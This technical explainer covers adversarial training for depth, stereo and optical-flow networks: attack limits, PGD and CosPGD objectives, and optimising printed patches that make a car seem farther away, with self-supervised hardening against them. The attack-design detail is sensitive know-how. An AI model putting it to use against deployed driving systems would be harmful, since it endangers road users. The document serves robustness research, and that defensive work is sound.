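# Adversarial training for depth and optical-flow networks

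## Depth and flow networks, their errors and their attackers

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks harder to fool. During training, an attack algorithm alters the images to make the network fail, and the training then adjusts the network until it copes with the altered images. The resulting network is called a hardened model. Most of the method was developed for image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. Depth networks instead estimate how far away the surface shown at each pixel is, and optical-flow networks estimate how far it has moved since the last frame. Small image changes or a printed pattern can make these estimates badly wrong, and several parts of the classifier method must change before it works for these networks.

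### What the networks take in and put out

A monocular depth network takes one color image and outputs a depth map, which gives the distance from the camera at each pixel. The survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes metric depth, in meters, from relative depth, which is correct only up to an unknown scale and sometimes an unknown shift. A single image does not determine depth by itself, because a small object nearby and a large one far off can produce the same picture. The network therefore has to rely on regularities in its training data, such as how large cars usually look at a given distance.

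A stereo network takes two images from cameras a known distance apart and outputs disparity, the sideways shift of each point between the two images. Depth is Z = f · B / d, where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the cameras and d is the disparity. With f = 720 pixels and B = 0.54 m, a disparity of 20 pixels means a depth of about 19 m, and 10 pixels means about 39 m.

Small adversarial changes to the images can make a stereo network predict the wrong depth even for textured surfaces that both cameras see, where the two images determine the depth. *Stereopagnosia* (Wong, Mundhra and Soatto, 2020) tested three stereo networks. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, left their error roughly constant. A single gradient step with the same limit raised the share of wrong pixels in one of them, PSMNet, from 3.27 to 97.33 percent. A limit of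 0.002, about half a brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image, still raised it to 38.11 percent.

An optical-flow network takes two successive video frames and outputs a two-dimensional vector for each pixel, giving its horizontal and vertical displacement in pixels. As in stereo, the network must find the same point in both images, but in flow the point may have moved in any direction, because the camera or the object moved.

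For a car that steers by cameras, the dangerous depth error is an overestimate, because the car brakes late if the vehicle ahead seems farther away than it is. Cheng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*, reproduced an earlier attack in which a moving car carries a printed pattern on its rear. The depth map from Monodepth2, a widely used monocular network, had a hole where the car should have been. In their digital tests, altering a tenth of the pixels in a car's picture produced a mean depth error of 6.08 m, the distance a car travels in nearly half a second at 50 km/h.

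Flow errors can hide a moving object or make one appear where there is none. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks*, Schrodi, Saikia and Brox (2021) steered flow networks toward whatever output they chose, including a motion field in the shape of the number 42, by changing each pixel value by at most 0.02. These experiments measured only the networks' output maps. A complete car's reaction would depend on its planner and on whether it also carries radar or LiDAR (a laser scanner that measures distance directly).

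### How the networks learn

In supervised training, a loss function compares the network's map with measured values, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss. The simplest losses are the mean absolute difference and the mean squared difference over all pixels with a measurement. For driving scenes, the measurements usually come from LiDAR, whose beams hit few pixels. Liu and colleagues put the coverage at about 5 percent of each image in KITTI, the driving dataset used in much of the work on hardening. Flow networks commonly start training on rendered scenes, where the software provides the motion of every pixel.

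Self-supervised depth training uses no depth measurements. The network receives two neighboring views, from a stereo rig or consecutive video frames, and the training procedure uses the estimated depth and the camera motion to reconstruct one view from the other. Where the depth is wrong, the reconstructed image tends not to match the real one, and that mismatch is the loss.

### Two readings of the same error

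Three measures recur in the literature on hardening. Each compares the network's estimate with a reference, pixel by pixel.

- ABSE, the mean absolute error in meters, averages |estimate − reference|. If the references are 10 m and 20 m and the estimates 11 m and 23 m, the ABSE is 2 m.
- The δ < 1.25 accuracy is the share of pixels where the larger of the two depths is less than 1.25 times the smaller. At a reference of 10 m, an estimate of 12 m passes and one of 13 m fails.
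- EPE, the end-point error of optical flow, is the mean length of the difference between estimated and reference vectors. An estimate of (3, 4) where the reference is (0, 0) has an error of 5 pixels.

The error on clean images is measured against the ground truth, but on attacked images it can be measured against either the ground truth or the same network's output on the unaltered image. Suppose a wall is 10 m away, and the network estimates 12 m from the clean image and 8 m from the attacked one. The error relative to the ground truth is 2 m in both cases, so the attack seems to have had no effect, but it moved the estimate by 4 m relative to the clean output.

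Papers measure error against either the true depth or flow or the network's output on the clean images. Wong and colleagues count errors against LiDAR, and Schrodi and colleagues compute end-point error (EPE) against the true flow, with the true motion set to zero under a pasted patch. Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn (2022), in *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow*, argue for the clean output. They write that distance from the truth mixes a network's accuracy with its stability, and that nobody knows the exact true flow of an image pair once all its pixels have been altered. Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2025) also favor the clean output in *RobustSpring*, a benchmark for flow and stereo under noise, blur and bad weather, but warn that a network that always gives the same output is perfectly stable and useless.

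The choice of reference, either the truth or the network's clean output, changes what an error figure means. In tests by Schrodi and colleagues, RAFT, a strong flow network from 2020, had an EPE of 5.86 pixels on clean KITTI images and 8.48 under a patch attack. Both were measured against the truth, so most of the error under attack was there before the attack. Cheng and colleagues use both references in one paper and call both results ABSE. Their hardened Monodepth2 has a clean ABSE of 2.16 m, measured against KITTI's depth data. Its ABSE under attack, in scenes with a pasted object, is 0.25 m, measured against its own output on the unattacked scene, so the two figures can't be compared directly. For a car, the distance from the truth matters most in the end. The distance from the clean output isolates the effect of the attack, but it means little unless the clean accuracy is reported with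 it.

### What an attacker may change

An attack needs a limit on how much it can change the image, since replacing the image entirely would ruin the depth map. These limits differ in how they measure the size of δ, the difference between the altered and the original image (unrelated to the δ in the accuracy measure).

| Kind of change | What the limit restricts | Typical limit | What a real attacker needs |
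|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | the largest change to any pixel value | 8/255, about 0.03 | access to the images between camera and network, and the network's weights or a close substitute |
| L2 | the total energy of the change, i.e. the square root of the summed squares | an average distortion of 1 percent of the color range | the same |
| L0 | the share of pixels that change, each by any amount | one tenth of the pixels | the same, or a way to paint exact spots onto a real object |
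| Adversarial patch | the size of one connected region, with any pattern inside | about 2 percent of the image | a printer and a spot in the camera's view; weights or a substitute help in designing the pattern |

In a gray image of 100 pixels, changing every pixel by 0.1 has an L2 size of 1, and so does turning one pixel from black to white. An L2 limit of 1 allows either change, an L-infinity limit of 0.1 allows only the first, and an L0 limit of one pixel allows only the second. L2 figures from different papers may not be directly comparable, since Schmalfuss and colleagues scale the limit to the size of the image, while Cheng and colleagues report raw totals of 8, 16 and 24.

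The last column of the table matters most for judging a threat. Perturbations that cover the whole image are usually specific to one image pair, so an attacker would need access to the car's software and would have to compute a new perturbation for every pair of frames. Schrodi and colleagues also looked for a universal perturbation, one fixed pattern that works on any frame, and found no severe effect when its size was limited to small values. They conclude that flow networks are safe from such attacks as long as the attacker cannot access the image stream. That conclusion is reasonable, but tests on a handful of networks don't rule out a more effective universal pattern.

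A patch needs none of this access, but it has to keep working as light, distance and viewing angle change. Cheng and colleagues explain that physical attackers therefore put no limit on how strong the colors are. Mathematically, a patch is an L0 change to neighboring pixels, and Schmalfuss and colleagues classify it that way. Cheng and colleagues use this similarity to prepare for patches they cannot foresee, training with scattered L0 changes on the picture of a car.

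### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Written as a formula, adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even when an attacker makes it as large as the limit allows:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\ L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here x is the input (one image for monocular depth, two for stereo or flow) and y is the reference output. The network f has weights θ. The perturbation δ has one part for each image the attacker may alter, and S is the set of allowed perturbations, for instance all those with no entry above 0.03 that keep pixel values between 0 and 1. L is the loss, and E is the average over the training data.

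The inner maximization is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimization is the trainer's. For each batch of images, the attacker holds θ fixed and searches for a harmful δ. The trainer then holds δ fixed and adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the altered images. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the search takes a limited number of gradient steps. The hardened model is trained against the perturbations this search finds, and a better search, or a different S, may still find other harmful ones. The attacker's objective can also differ from L. In Cheng and colleagues' training, the attack tries to increase an object's estimated depth, while the trainer minimizes a reconstruction error.

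### From labels to maps

An attack on a classifier succeeds when the label flips, and the strongest attack flips it with the smallest change. Schmalfuss and colleagues point out that this definition doesn't work for optical flow, because there is no wrong class to reach and it is unclear whether a network can produce a given wrong flow field at all. They instead fix the size of the perturbation and measure how much damage it can do.

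Success then becomes a matter of degree. An attack will still shift a hardened depth network's predictions by some amount, and somebody has to decide whether 0.25 m is tolerable and 1.5 m is not. A threshold gives a yes-or-no result. Wong and colleagues call a pixel wrong when its disparity is off by more than 3 pixels and by more than 5 percent of the true value. This measure can saturate. Under their iterative attacks at a limit of 0.02, two of the three stereo networks reached 100 percent wrong pixels, after which larger errors could not raise the score.

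The reference y is also harder to obtain. A person can label a whole image in a few seconds, while a depth map needs a sensor and still has holes. Where no measurement exists, the trainer must replace y in the formula above with something else, such as the original network's output on the clean image (a pseudo-label) or the view reconstruction of self-supervised training. A pattern on the back of a car does not change the correct depth, but a patch pasted at the same position in both frames does change the correct flow, because the patch is stationary in the image.

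### Old networks, new encoders

Nearly all the evidence on hardening comes from networks of 2015 to 2021. Schrodi and colleagues fine-tuned RAFT, the 2018 network PWC-Net and their own enlarged version of the 2015 network FlowNetC. Wong and colleagues used stereo networks from 2018 to 2020. Cheng and colleagues worked mainly with Monodepth2 and DepthHints, both from 2019, and ran a smaller test on the later Manydepth. A university group can retrain these compact models on one or a few graphics cards.

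The current monocular depth estimators in the survey by Liu and colleagues start from large pretrained image models such as DINOv2, DINOv3 or Stable Diffusion. One of them, Depth Anything, learned from 1.5 million labeled and 62 million unlabeled images. The survey uses "robustness" to mean good results on unfamiliar scenes and cameras, not resistance to attack, which larger models and datasets have not provided. In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025), depth models built on DINOv2 had root-mean-square errors of 0.49 and 0.46 on clean indoor images, and perturbations with an L-infinity limit of 8/255 raised those errors significantly. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) uses the same limit to attack a DINOv2 depth estimator and proposes a defense that is applied at inference and does not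 change the training.

Such remedies are worth looking for because many systems keep a pretrained encoder frozen and train only a small part on top. *Dithering Defense* (2026) gives the example of PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about images, where hardening the frozen encoder would mean retraining the entire model. A small depth head on a frozen DINOv2 encoder has a similar problem, since the head can learn to compensate for some damage but the features it receives stay as fragile as before. The errors measured on Monodepth2 or RAFT, in meters and pixels, are good evidence about how adversarial training behaves on per-pixel tasks, but much weaker evidence about the depth estimator that an engineer would install in 2026.

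## How the training attack is computed

To attack a network during training, an algorithm needs an objective to increase or decrease, a limit on how much it can change the input, and a rule for choosing each step. For a classifier, the objective is usually the loss on the correct label. Cheng and colleagues feed their depth networks images of 1024 × 320 pixels, so the objective must combine the errors of 327,680 depth estimates into one number. How it combines them affects which failures occur during training.

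### Squared and absolute error

The simplest objectives compare the attacked map with a reference map at every pixel and average either the absolute or the squared differences. Suppose one perturbation makes 10 pixels of a 100-pixel depth map wrong by 10 m each, and another makes all 100 wrong by 1 m. The mean absolute difference is 1 m in both cases, but the mean squared difference is 10 m² for the first and 1 m² for the second.

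| | 10 pixels wrong by 10 m | 100 pixels wrong by 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 1 m | 1 m |
| Mean squared error | 10 m² | 1 m² |
| Pixels wrong by more than 3 m | 10 percent | none |

A prediction that is 1 m off at every pixel has the same mean absolute error as one that is 10 m off at a tenth of the pixels and correct elsewhere, but the second has ten times the mean squared error. The derivative of e² is 2e, so a pixel that is already 10 m off has ten times the influence on the attack's next step of a pixel that is 1 m off. The derivative of |e| has the same size for both. An attack that maximizes squared error therefore tends to deepen the damage it has already done, and the network trains mostly on deep local holes. That may be the right emphasis for a car, since a hole where the vehicle ahead should be is worse than a scene that is uniformly 1 m off. Squared error doesn't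 guarantee such holes, though, because depth networks tend to produce smooth maps, and there may be no allowed perturbation that moves a few pixels by 10 m without changing their neighbors.

The attack can maximize the error against the measured depth or against the network's own output on the clean image. With measured depth, the attack gets no direct signal from the many pixels that LiDAR misses. The network's output covers every pixel, but at the unaltered image the error against it is zero, and so is the gradient of the squared error. A search that starts there never moves, so the usual remedy is to start from random noise within the perturbation limit.

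### Direction, target maps and inverse depth

Ranjan, Janai and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Optical Flow*, chose an objective that turns flow vectors around. They optimized a patch p to minimize the cosine of the angle between the clean flow (u, v) and the flow (ũ, ṽ) that the network estimates once the patch is in both frames:

$$\min_{p}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(u,v)\cdot(\tilde u,\tilde v)}{\|(u,v)\|\,\|(\tilde u,\tilde v)\|}\right]$$

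The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when the flow has reversed. It ignores length, so if the clean vector is (10, 0), an attacked vector of (20, 0) has a cosine of 1, the same as with no attack, despite an end-point error of 10 pixels. An attacked vector of (−1, 0) has an error of 11 pixels and a cosine of −1, the best possible score for the attacker. Motion of 0.2 pixels on a distant wall also counts as much as motion of 50 pixels on a passing car. A network trained only on this objective would get little practice with flow that has the right direction but the wrong length.

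Ranjan and colleagues used the network's own flow prediction on clean images as the reference because KITTI has only 200 annotated training examples for flow, while the unlabeled recordings gave them about 32,000 frames.

Another option is to pick a wrong answer in advance and minimize the distance between it and the network's output. *CosPGD* (Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, 2023) uses a flow field of zeros, meaning that nothing moves. Schmalfuss and colleagues also proposed the flow predicted from the clean images, with its sign reversed. Neither target requires ground truth, and the search can start from the clean image because the clean output is usually far from the target. The drawback for training is that every attack pushes the output toward the same kind of wrong answer.

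For depth, *Adversarial Training of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation Against Physical-World Attacks* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2023), the conference version of the 2024 paper, uses an attack that tries to make an object seem farther away by minimizing the mean of (1/D)², where D is the estimated depth. Moving an estimate from 5 to 10 m lowers (1/D)² by 0.03, while moving it from 10 to 50 m lowers it by less than 0.01. The attack therefore focuses on near surfaces and gains little from sending a few pixels toward infinity. Maximizing D instead would favor the move from 10 to 50 m, which adds 40 to the objective, over the move from 5 to 10 m, which adds 5. Because the attack never tries to make an object look closer than it is, training with it doesn't directly train the network against patterns that make a car brake for an obstacle that isn't there.

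### Weighting pixels by how wrong they already are

Researchers first dealt with concentrated damage in semantic segmentation, where a network assigns each pixel a class such as road or car. An attack that sums the loss over all pixels can keep raising it on pixels that are already misclassified, which adds no new errors. SegPGD, a 2022 attack by Gu and colleagues, gives more weight to pixels that are still classified correctly. The weights of correct and wrong pixels become equal toward the end of the search, because few correct pixels remain by then. This weighting doesn't carry over directly to depth and flow, where a prediction isn't simply correct or wrong.

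Agnihotri and colleagues replace that test with a similarity score. At each pixel i, CosPGD passes the network's output f and the reference y through a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. It then takes the cosine between the two lists and multiplies the pixel's loss by it:

$$w_i=\cos\big(\mathrm{softmax}(f_i),\,\mathrm{softmax}(y_i)\big),\qquad J=\sum_i w_i\,L(f_i,y_i)$$

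Pixels whose output is still close to the reference get a weight w near 1, and the weight falls as the output moves away. For example, a reference flow of (2, 0) has a softmax of (0.88, 0.12). If the attacked output is (0, 2), its softmax is (0.12, 0.88) and the weight falls to 0.27. When the attack has a target map, the weight is 1 − w, so pixels far from the target count most. In that case the search lowers J.

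However, the softmax is an awkward choice for regression. Adding the same number to both flow components doesn't change it, so an output of (12, 10) still has a weight of 1, although it lies 14 pixels from the reference. The problem is worse for depth, because a depth network outputs one number per pixel and the softmax of one number is always 1. With w equal to 1 everywhere, untargeted CosPGD becomes an ordinary attack, and a targeted attack has nothing to optimize because its weight, 1 − w, is always 0. Agnihotri and colleagues list disparity among the tasks their method suits, but their experiments cover segmentation, flow and image restoration. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) calls CosPGD the state of the art for pixel-wise prediction in general. For depth, the formula would need another similarity measure, perhaps one that falls as the relative depth error grows.

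### The steps of PGD

Whatever the objective J, the standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). From the current image xᵗ it computes

$$x^{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(x+\mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla J(x^{t})-x\big)\Big)$$

where x is the clean image, ε the L-infinity limit and α the step size. A forward pass through the network gives J, and a backward pass gives its gradient with respect to every pixel value. PGD keeps only the sign, so each value moves by α, however small its gradient. The inner clip returns the total change to the allowed range, and the outer one keeps the result a valid image. If the attacker wants J to fall, as with a target map or inverse depth, the plus sign before α becomes a minus. Under an L2 limit, the projection shrinks the whole perturbation until its total size fits.

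Cheng and colleagues take 10 steps of 2.5ε/10 each. Their training limit is ε = 0.1, so each step is 0.025 and a pixel value of 0.50 can move between 0.40 and 0.60. If the random start puts the pixel at 0.42 and the gradient stays positive, it reaches 0.595 after seven steps, and clipping stops it at 0.60 on the eighth. The full range is 2ε, or eight steps, so ten steps can reach either edge from any starting point, with two left over for changes of direction. Cheng and colleagues give this reach as their reason for the setting. Their limit of 0.1 is about 25 brightness levels in an 8-bit image, roughly three times the common 8/255.

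The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single signed step. Its iterative version, I-FGSM, repeats small steps and clips them as PGD does, but normally starts from the clean image. The gradient there is zero if the reference is the network's own clean output, so I-FGSM needs ground truth or a target map instead.

Whether a better objective makes any difference can depend on the number of steps. Agnihotri and colleagues attacked the flow network RAFT on KITTI with a limit of 8/255 and a step size of 0.01, aiming for zero flow. The table gives the mean distance in pixels between the network's output and that target, so lower values mean a stronger attack.

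| Steps | PGD | CosPGD |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.7 | 20.6 |
| 5 | 14.4 | 14.3 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 9.0 |
| 20 | 8.1 | 6.5 |
| 40 | 7.3 | 4.8 |

Three steps of 0.01 add up to 0.03, but the allowed range is about 0.063 wide, so three steps can't cross it from a random start. The rule of Cheng and colleagues would have made each step about 0.026. CosPGD's weighting adds almost no computing time. On a KITTI set, 40 steps took 37 minutes with PGD and 38 with CosPGD. Nearly all the computing time goes to the steps, which have to be repeated for every training batch.

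The targeted results support the idea that CosPGD spreads the error over more pixels, because it brought more pixels close to the target and left fewer far away from it. The untargeted results are less clear. PGD and CosPGD produced about the same end-point error, but CosPGD produced a lower share of outliers, which are pixels whose error exceeds a small threshold. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that PGD changes a few pixels drastically and CosPGD changes many moderately. But if the mean error is the same and fewer pixels are outliers, those outliers will usually have larger errors, which suggests the opposite. Their error maps do show the pattern they describe, but only for four images. Under an L2 limit, CosPGD performed about as well as the attack by Schmalfuss and colleagues, which minimizes the plain average end-point error to a target, so weighting is not the only way to make a strong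 flow attack.

A stronger attack is useful for adversarial training only if it leaves the network more robust, and the tests of CosPGD in training are on segmentation. Agnihotri and colleagues trained a U-Net on each of three attacks, with three attack steps per batch, and then attacked each network with 100 steps of CosPGD. The network trained on CosPGD kept a mean intersection over union (the overlap between predicted and true regions) of 30.6 percent, against 7.3 for SegPGD and 6.3 for PGD. For DeepLabV3, all three training attacks gave about 13 percent. Because the choice of attack mattered for only one of the two architectures, the U-Net result is weak evidence for how CosPGD would perform in flow training.

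### Changing a few pixels by any amount

To prepare the network for printed patches, Cheng and colleagues let the training attack change up to a tenth of an object's pixels by any amount. A gradient search can't use the number of changed pixels directly, because a pixel counts as one whether it has changed by 0.2 or 0.3. The count is therefore flat almost everywhere and gives the search no direction.

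Their substitute comes from research on backdoors, which are weaknesses in a classifier that a small pattern, the trigger, can exploit on almost any image. Defenders look for the smallest such pattern. An older search method, Neural Cleanse, optimized a pattern together with a mask that sets its strength at each pixel, but the resulting trigger depended on many faint changes. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with 32 × 32 pixel images. The Neural Cleanse trigger altered 725 pixels and worked on 66 percent of the images, while the paper's own trigger altered 39 and worked on 83 percent.

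The method of Tao and colleagues has no mask. Each color value of each pixel gets two free numbers, b_p for brightening and b_n for darkening. On a scale from 0 to 1, the version that Cheng and colleagues use sets the change to

$$\delta=\mathrm{clip}(b_p,0,1)-\mathrm{clip}(b_n,0,1)$$

and adds a penalty to the attack objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_{pixel}=\sum_{h,w}\max_{c}\tfrac12\Big(\tanh\frac{b_p}{\gamma}+1\Big)+\sum_{h,w}\max_{c}\tfrac12\Big(\tanh\frac{b_n}{\gamma}+1\Big)$$

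The sums run over all pixel positions. Tanh is an S-shaped function between −1 and 1, so each term rises from near 0 when b is far below zero, to ½ at b = 0, to near 1 when b is large. γ sets how steep this rise is. The maximum is taken over the three color channels c, so the penalty depends only on each pixel's most altered channel. If red has changed, green and blue can change by as much without increasing the penalty.

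Tao and colleagues use one curve for darkening and another for brightening, so that "no change" lies in the flat left tail of both. A single curve running from darkening to brightening would put "no change" on its steepest part, where the search is unlikely to settle.

Pixels end up either unchanged or strongly changed because of the shape of the penalty curve. With γ = 0.25, for example, raising b_p from 0 to 0.5 adds 0.48 to the penalty, and raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds only 0.02. Changing two pixels by half therefore adds 0.96, while changing one pixel completely adds 0.50, so a few strong changes add less to the penalty than many weak ones. If a pixel does little for the attack, the penalty drives its b_p below zero. There the clip makes the change exactly zero and cuts off the gradient of the attack objective, so only the penalty still acts on b_p, pushing it further down. Such a pixel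 seldom changes again, while b_p rises toward the maximum for pixels that help the attack a lot.

The strength of this effect depends on γ. Tao and colleagues use γ = 10 to keep the search smooth. If b ranges from 0 to 1, as in the formula for δ above, the penalty is then nearly proportional to the size of the change. Pixels whose effect outweighs the penalty still go to the maximum and the others still drop out, but a half-strength change now incurs only about half the full penalty.

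The penalty is also only a rough count of the changed pixels. A pixel with both numbers at zero is unchanged but contributes ½ + ½ = 1, as much as a fully changed pixel whose unused number is far below zero. The sum begins to resemble a count only after both numbers for the unchanged pixels have fallen well below zero, so Cheng and colleagues keep the true limit as a separate condition. Tao and colleagues put a weight on the penalty and adjust it during the search according to how often the trigger works. Cheng and colleagues' formula has no weight, and anyone who reimplements it will probably have to add one, because the penalty is a sum over every pixel in the car's picture, while the inverse-depth term starts near 0.04 for a car at 5 m.

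### Averaging over distances, angles and scenes

A pattern that fools the network in one photograph may fail when the car is 2 m farther away. Expectation over transformation, a method by Athalye and colleagues, optimizes one pattern for its average effect over many random placements. Cheng and colleagues use it to find a single δ for the picture of a car. Their complete attack is

$$\min_{b_p,\,b_n}\ \mathbb{E}_{z,\,\varphi,\,R}\Big[\mathrm{MSE}\big(D(I')^{-1},\,0\big)\Big]+\mathcal{L}_{pixel}\qquad\text{subject to } L_0(\delta)\le\varepsilon$$

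where z is the distance of the car, φ the viewing angle, R a street scene and I′ the scene with the altered car pasted in at that distance and angle. MSE is the mean squared difference, here between the inverse depth map and zero, and ε is now the allowed share of pixels.

Suppose the car is 8 m away in two scenes. One pattern moves the estimate to 16 m in one scene and leaves it at 8 m in the other, so the mean of (1/D)² is 0.0098. Another pattern moves the estimate to 13 m in both scenes, for a mean of 0.0059. The attack keeps the second pattern, although the first one caused the largest single error.

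The attack cannot average over all possible placements, so each step uses a random sample of them. Cheng and colleagues sample distances between 5 and 10 m, angles between −30 and 30 degrees, and backgrounds from KITTI. The network estimates depth for each scene with the pattern pasted in, and the gradient averaged over these scenes updates the shared pattern.

Distance matters most because it sets how many pixels the pattern covers. With a focal length of 720 pixels, a car 1.8 m wide spans about 260 pixels at 5 m, 130 at 10 m and 43 at 30 m. Cheng and colleagues trained Monodepth2 with six distance ranges, from a fixed 5 m up to 5–30 m, and tested every version between 5 and 30 m. Training at 5–10 m gave the most robust network. They argue that distant cars cover so few pixels that the network learns little from the weak attacks on them, while training at 5 m alone doesn't prepare it for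 smaller versions of the pattern. The angle had much less influence. After training at a fixed angle of 0 degrees, an attack on a tenth of the car's pixels caused a mean error of 0.271 m, against 0.251 m after training with angles up to 30 degrees either way.

Ranjan and colleagues average over video frames and positions in the image, but they vary the patch's size by only 5 percent and its rotation by 10 degrees. They also paste it at the same place in both frames, as if it were stuck to the windshield. A patch on another vehicle changes size and position far more, although they report that patches optimized this way also work when the patch moves.

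Averaging over placements makes the attack weaker at any one placement than an attack optimized for that placement alone. But an attacker who prints a pattern has to choose it before the car arrives, and the averaged attack simulates that situation.

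## Training depth networks without measured depth

The attack produces a picture of a car with a pattern that makes the network overestimate the car's distance. To train against the pattern, the trainer has to know the correct depth, but LiDAR measures it at only a few pixels. Cheng and colleagues check the network's estimate against a second view of the same scene. A correct depth estimate determines where each point of one image appears in the other, so comparing the colors at the two places can reveal an error.

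Cheng and colleagues train with an imaginary flat board that carries a life-size photograph of a car, in place of a real three-dimensional object. The geometry of a flat board takes a few lines of arithmetic, and a computer can paste the photograph into ordinary street images. A more obvious plan would be to alter real objects in many scenes and require the estimated depth to stay correct, but that would take a simulator that renders altered objects realistically from any viewpoint. There is also no way to enforce correctness without measured depth, and Cheng and colleagues warn that the network could settle on depths that are "incorrect (but robust)". They justify using a flat board by noting that physical attackers mostly attach patches to flat surfaces.

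### One round of training

1. The trainer takes two KITTI images that the car's left and right cameras recorded at the same moment. In the examples below, the left one is the target and the right one the source.
2. The trainer draws a random distance and viewing angle, from the same ranges as the attack, and pastes the car's photograph into both images as each camera would see it.
3. The attack alters up to a tenth of the car's pixels in a copy of the target, with the soft pixel count as its penalty. The source and the original target stay clean.
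4. The network estimates a depth map from the attacked target alone.
5. The trainer uses this depth map and the known camera positions to rebuild the clean target from the colors of the clean source.
6. The mismatch between the rebuilt target and the clean target is the loss, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce it.

Cheng and colleagues start from the published weights of Monodepth2 or DepthHints and repeat these steps for three passes through KITTI. They use a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the rate at which Monodepth2's original training ended. The car they paste in training is a black SUV. The second view and the pasted car are used only in training, and the hardened model still estimates depth from a single image.

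### Pasting the car into two views

Suppose the photograph is w pixels wide and h pixels high, and the real car's rear is W meters wide and H meters high. Pixel (a, b) of the photograph then lies on the board at

$$X=W\Big(\frac{a}{w}-\frac12\Big),\qquad Y=H\Big(\frac{b}{h}-\frac12\Big)$$

The center of the board is straight ahead of the left camera at distance z, and the board is turned by the angle φ. Seen from that camera, the point has the coordinates

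$$x=X\cos\varphi,\qquad y=Y,\qquad Z=z+X\sin\varphi$$

where Z is its depth. With a focal length of f pixels and the middle of the image at column c, the point appears in the left image at column u, and in the right image at column uₛ of the same row:

$$u=\frac{f\,x}{Z}+c,\qquad u_s=\frac{f\,(x-B)}{Z}+c=u-\frac{f\,B}{Z}$$

B is the distance between the cameras, 0.54 m in KITTI. With an assumed focal length of 720 pixels, a car 1.8 m wide and 10 m away extends from 65 pixels left of the middle of the left image to 65 pixels right of it. In the right image, the whole car is 38.9 pixels further to the left. If the car is treated as a flat board and turned by 30 degrees, its left edge is 9.55 m away and its right edge 10.45 m. The two edges shift by 40.7 and 37.2 pixels, so the car is 3.5 pixels wider in the right image than in the left.

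The photographer has to stand level with the car's center and look straight at it. Cheng and colleagues then cut the car out along its outline but keep its shadow. They asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate pasted scenes from 1 (a car projected at random) to 10 (a real stereo picture). The average was 7.7 for the car's size, 7.4 for the lighting and 7.2 for its location. The location score may be the lowest because the equations put the board's center on the camera's axis at every distance, so the car always appears in the middle of the image. On a level road, a real car appears lower in the image when it is close and rises toward the horizon as it drives away.

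### Rebuilding the target

For each pixel (u, v) of the target, the network's estimate D(u, v) from the attacked image gives a point in space. The trainer moves that point into the source camera's coordinates and projects it onto the source image:

$$\mathbf{x}_t=D(u,v)\,K^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}u\\v\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathbf{x}_s=T\,\mathbf{x}_t,\qquad \begin{pmatrix}u_s\\v_s\\1\end{pmatrix}=\frac{1}{Z_s}\,K\,\mathbf{x}_s$$

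K is a matrix that contains the focal length and the middle of the image, T is the rotation and translation from one camera to the other, and Zₛ is the point's depth in the source camera. The rebuilt target then takes its color at (u, v) from the source at (uₛ, vₛ). Between KITTI's two cameras, T is a pure sideways shift, so the three steps shrink to

$$u_s=u-\frac{f\,B}{D(u,v)},\qquad v_s=v$$

This is the pasting formula with the network's estimate in place of the true depth. If the estimate is right, the trainer looks up the point in the source image that shows the same spot on the car.

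The lookup position usually falls between two pixels. At column 461.3, the rebuilt color is 70 percent of the color at 461 and 30 percent of the color at 462. A small change in depth changes these percentages, which slightly changes the rebuilt color and the loss. The loss therefore has a gradient with respect to depth, which the training algorithm needs to adjust the network's weights.

Cheng and colleagues also describe a version for ordinary video, in which a second network estimates T from two successive frames. Their hardening runs use stereo pairs, where T is known and the 0.54 m baseline fixes the scale in meters. Doubling both B and D in the formula gives the same uₛ, so a network that also has to estimate the camera motion can learn depths that are wrong by a common factor without any increase in the loss. For this reason, Godard, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2018), who introduced Monodepth2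 in *Digging Into Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation*, had to rescale each depth map from their video-trained networks to the median of the measured depth before scoring it. They did not have to do this for the networks trained with stereo.

Training on two images recorded at the same moment also avoids an error that video causes with moving vehicles. In video, a car that drives ahead at the same speed as the camera stays in the same place in successive frames, just as an infinitely distant object would. Godard and colleagues describe the resulting "holes" of infinite depth in the predictions of networks trained on video. These holes look much like the damage that the patch attack causes.

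### Measuring the mismatch

The loss for a pixel is Monodepth2's photometric error, which combines the color difference with a measure of local structure:

$$pe(I_a,I_b)=\frac{\alpha}{2}\big(1-\mathrm{SSIM}(I_a,I_b)\big)+(1-\alpha)\,|I_a-I_b|,\qquad \alpha=0.85$$

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two small windows, here 3 × 3 pixels, and equals 1 if they are identical. For a window with an SSIM of 0.6 and a color difference of 0.1, the structure term contributes 0.425 · (1 − 0.6) = 0.17 and the color term 0.15 · 0.1 = 0.015, for a total of 0.185. Most of the loss therefore comes from edges and texture that don't line up, rather than from a general difference in brightness.

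Godard and colleagues add a smoothness penalty with a weight of 0.001:

$$L_s=|\partial_x d^*|\,e^{-|\partial_x I|}+|\partial_y d^*|\,e^{-|\partial_y I|}$$

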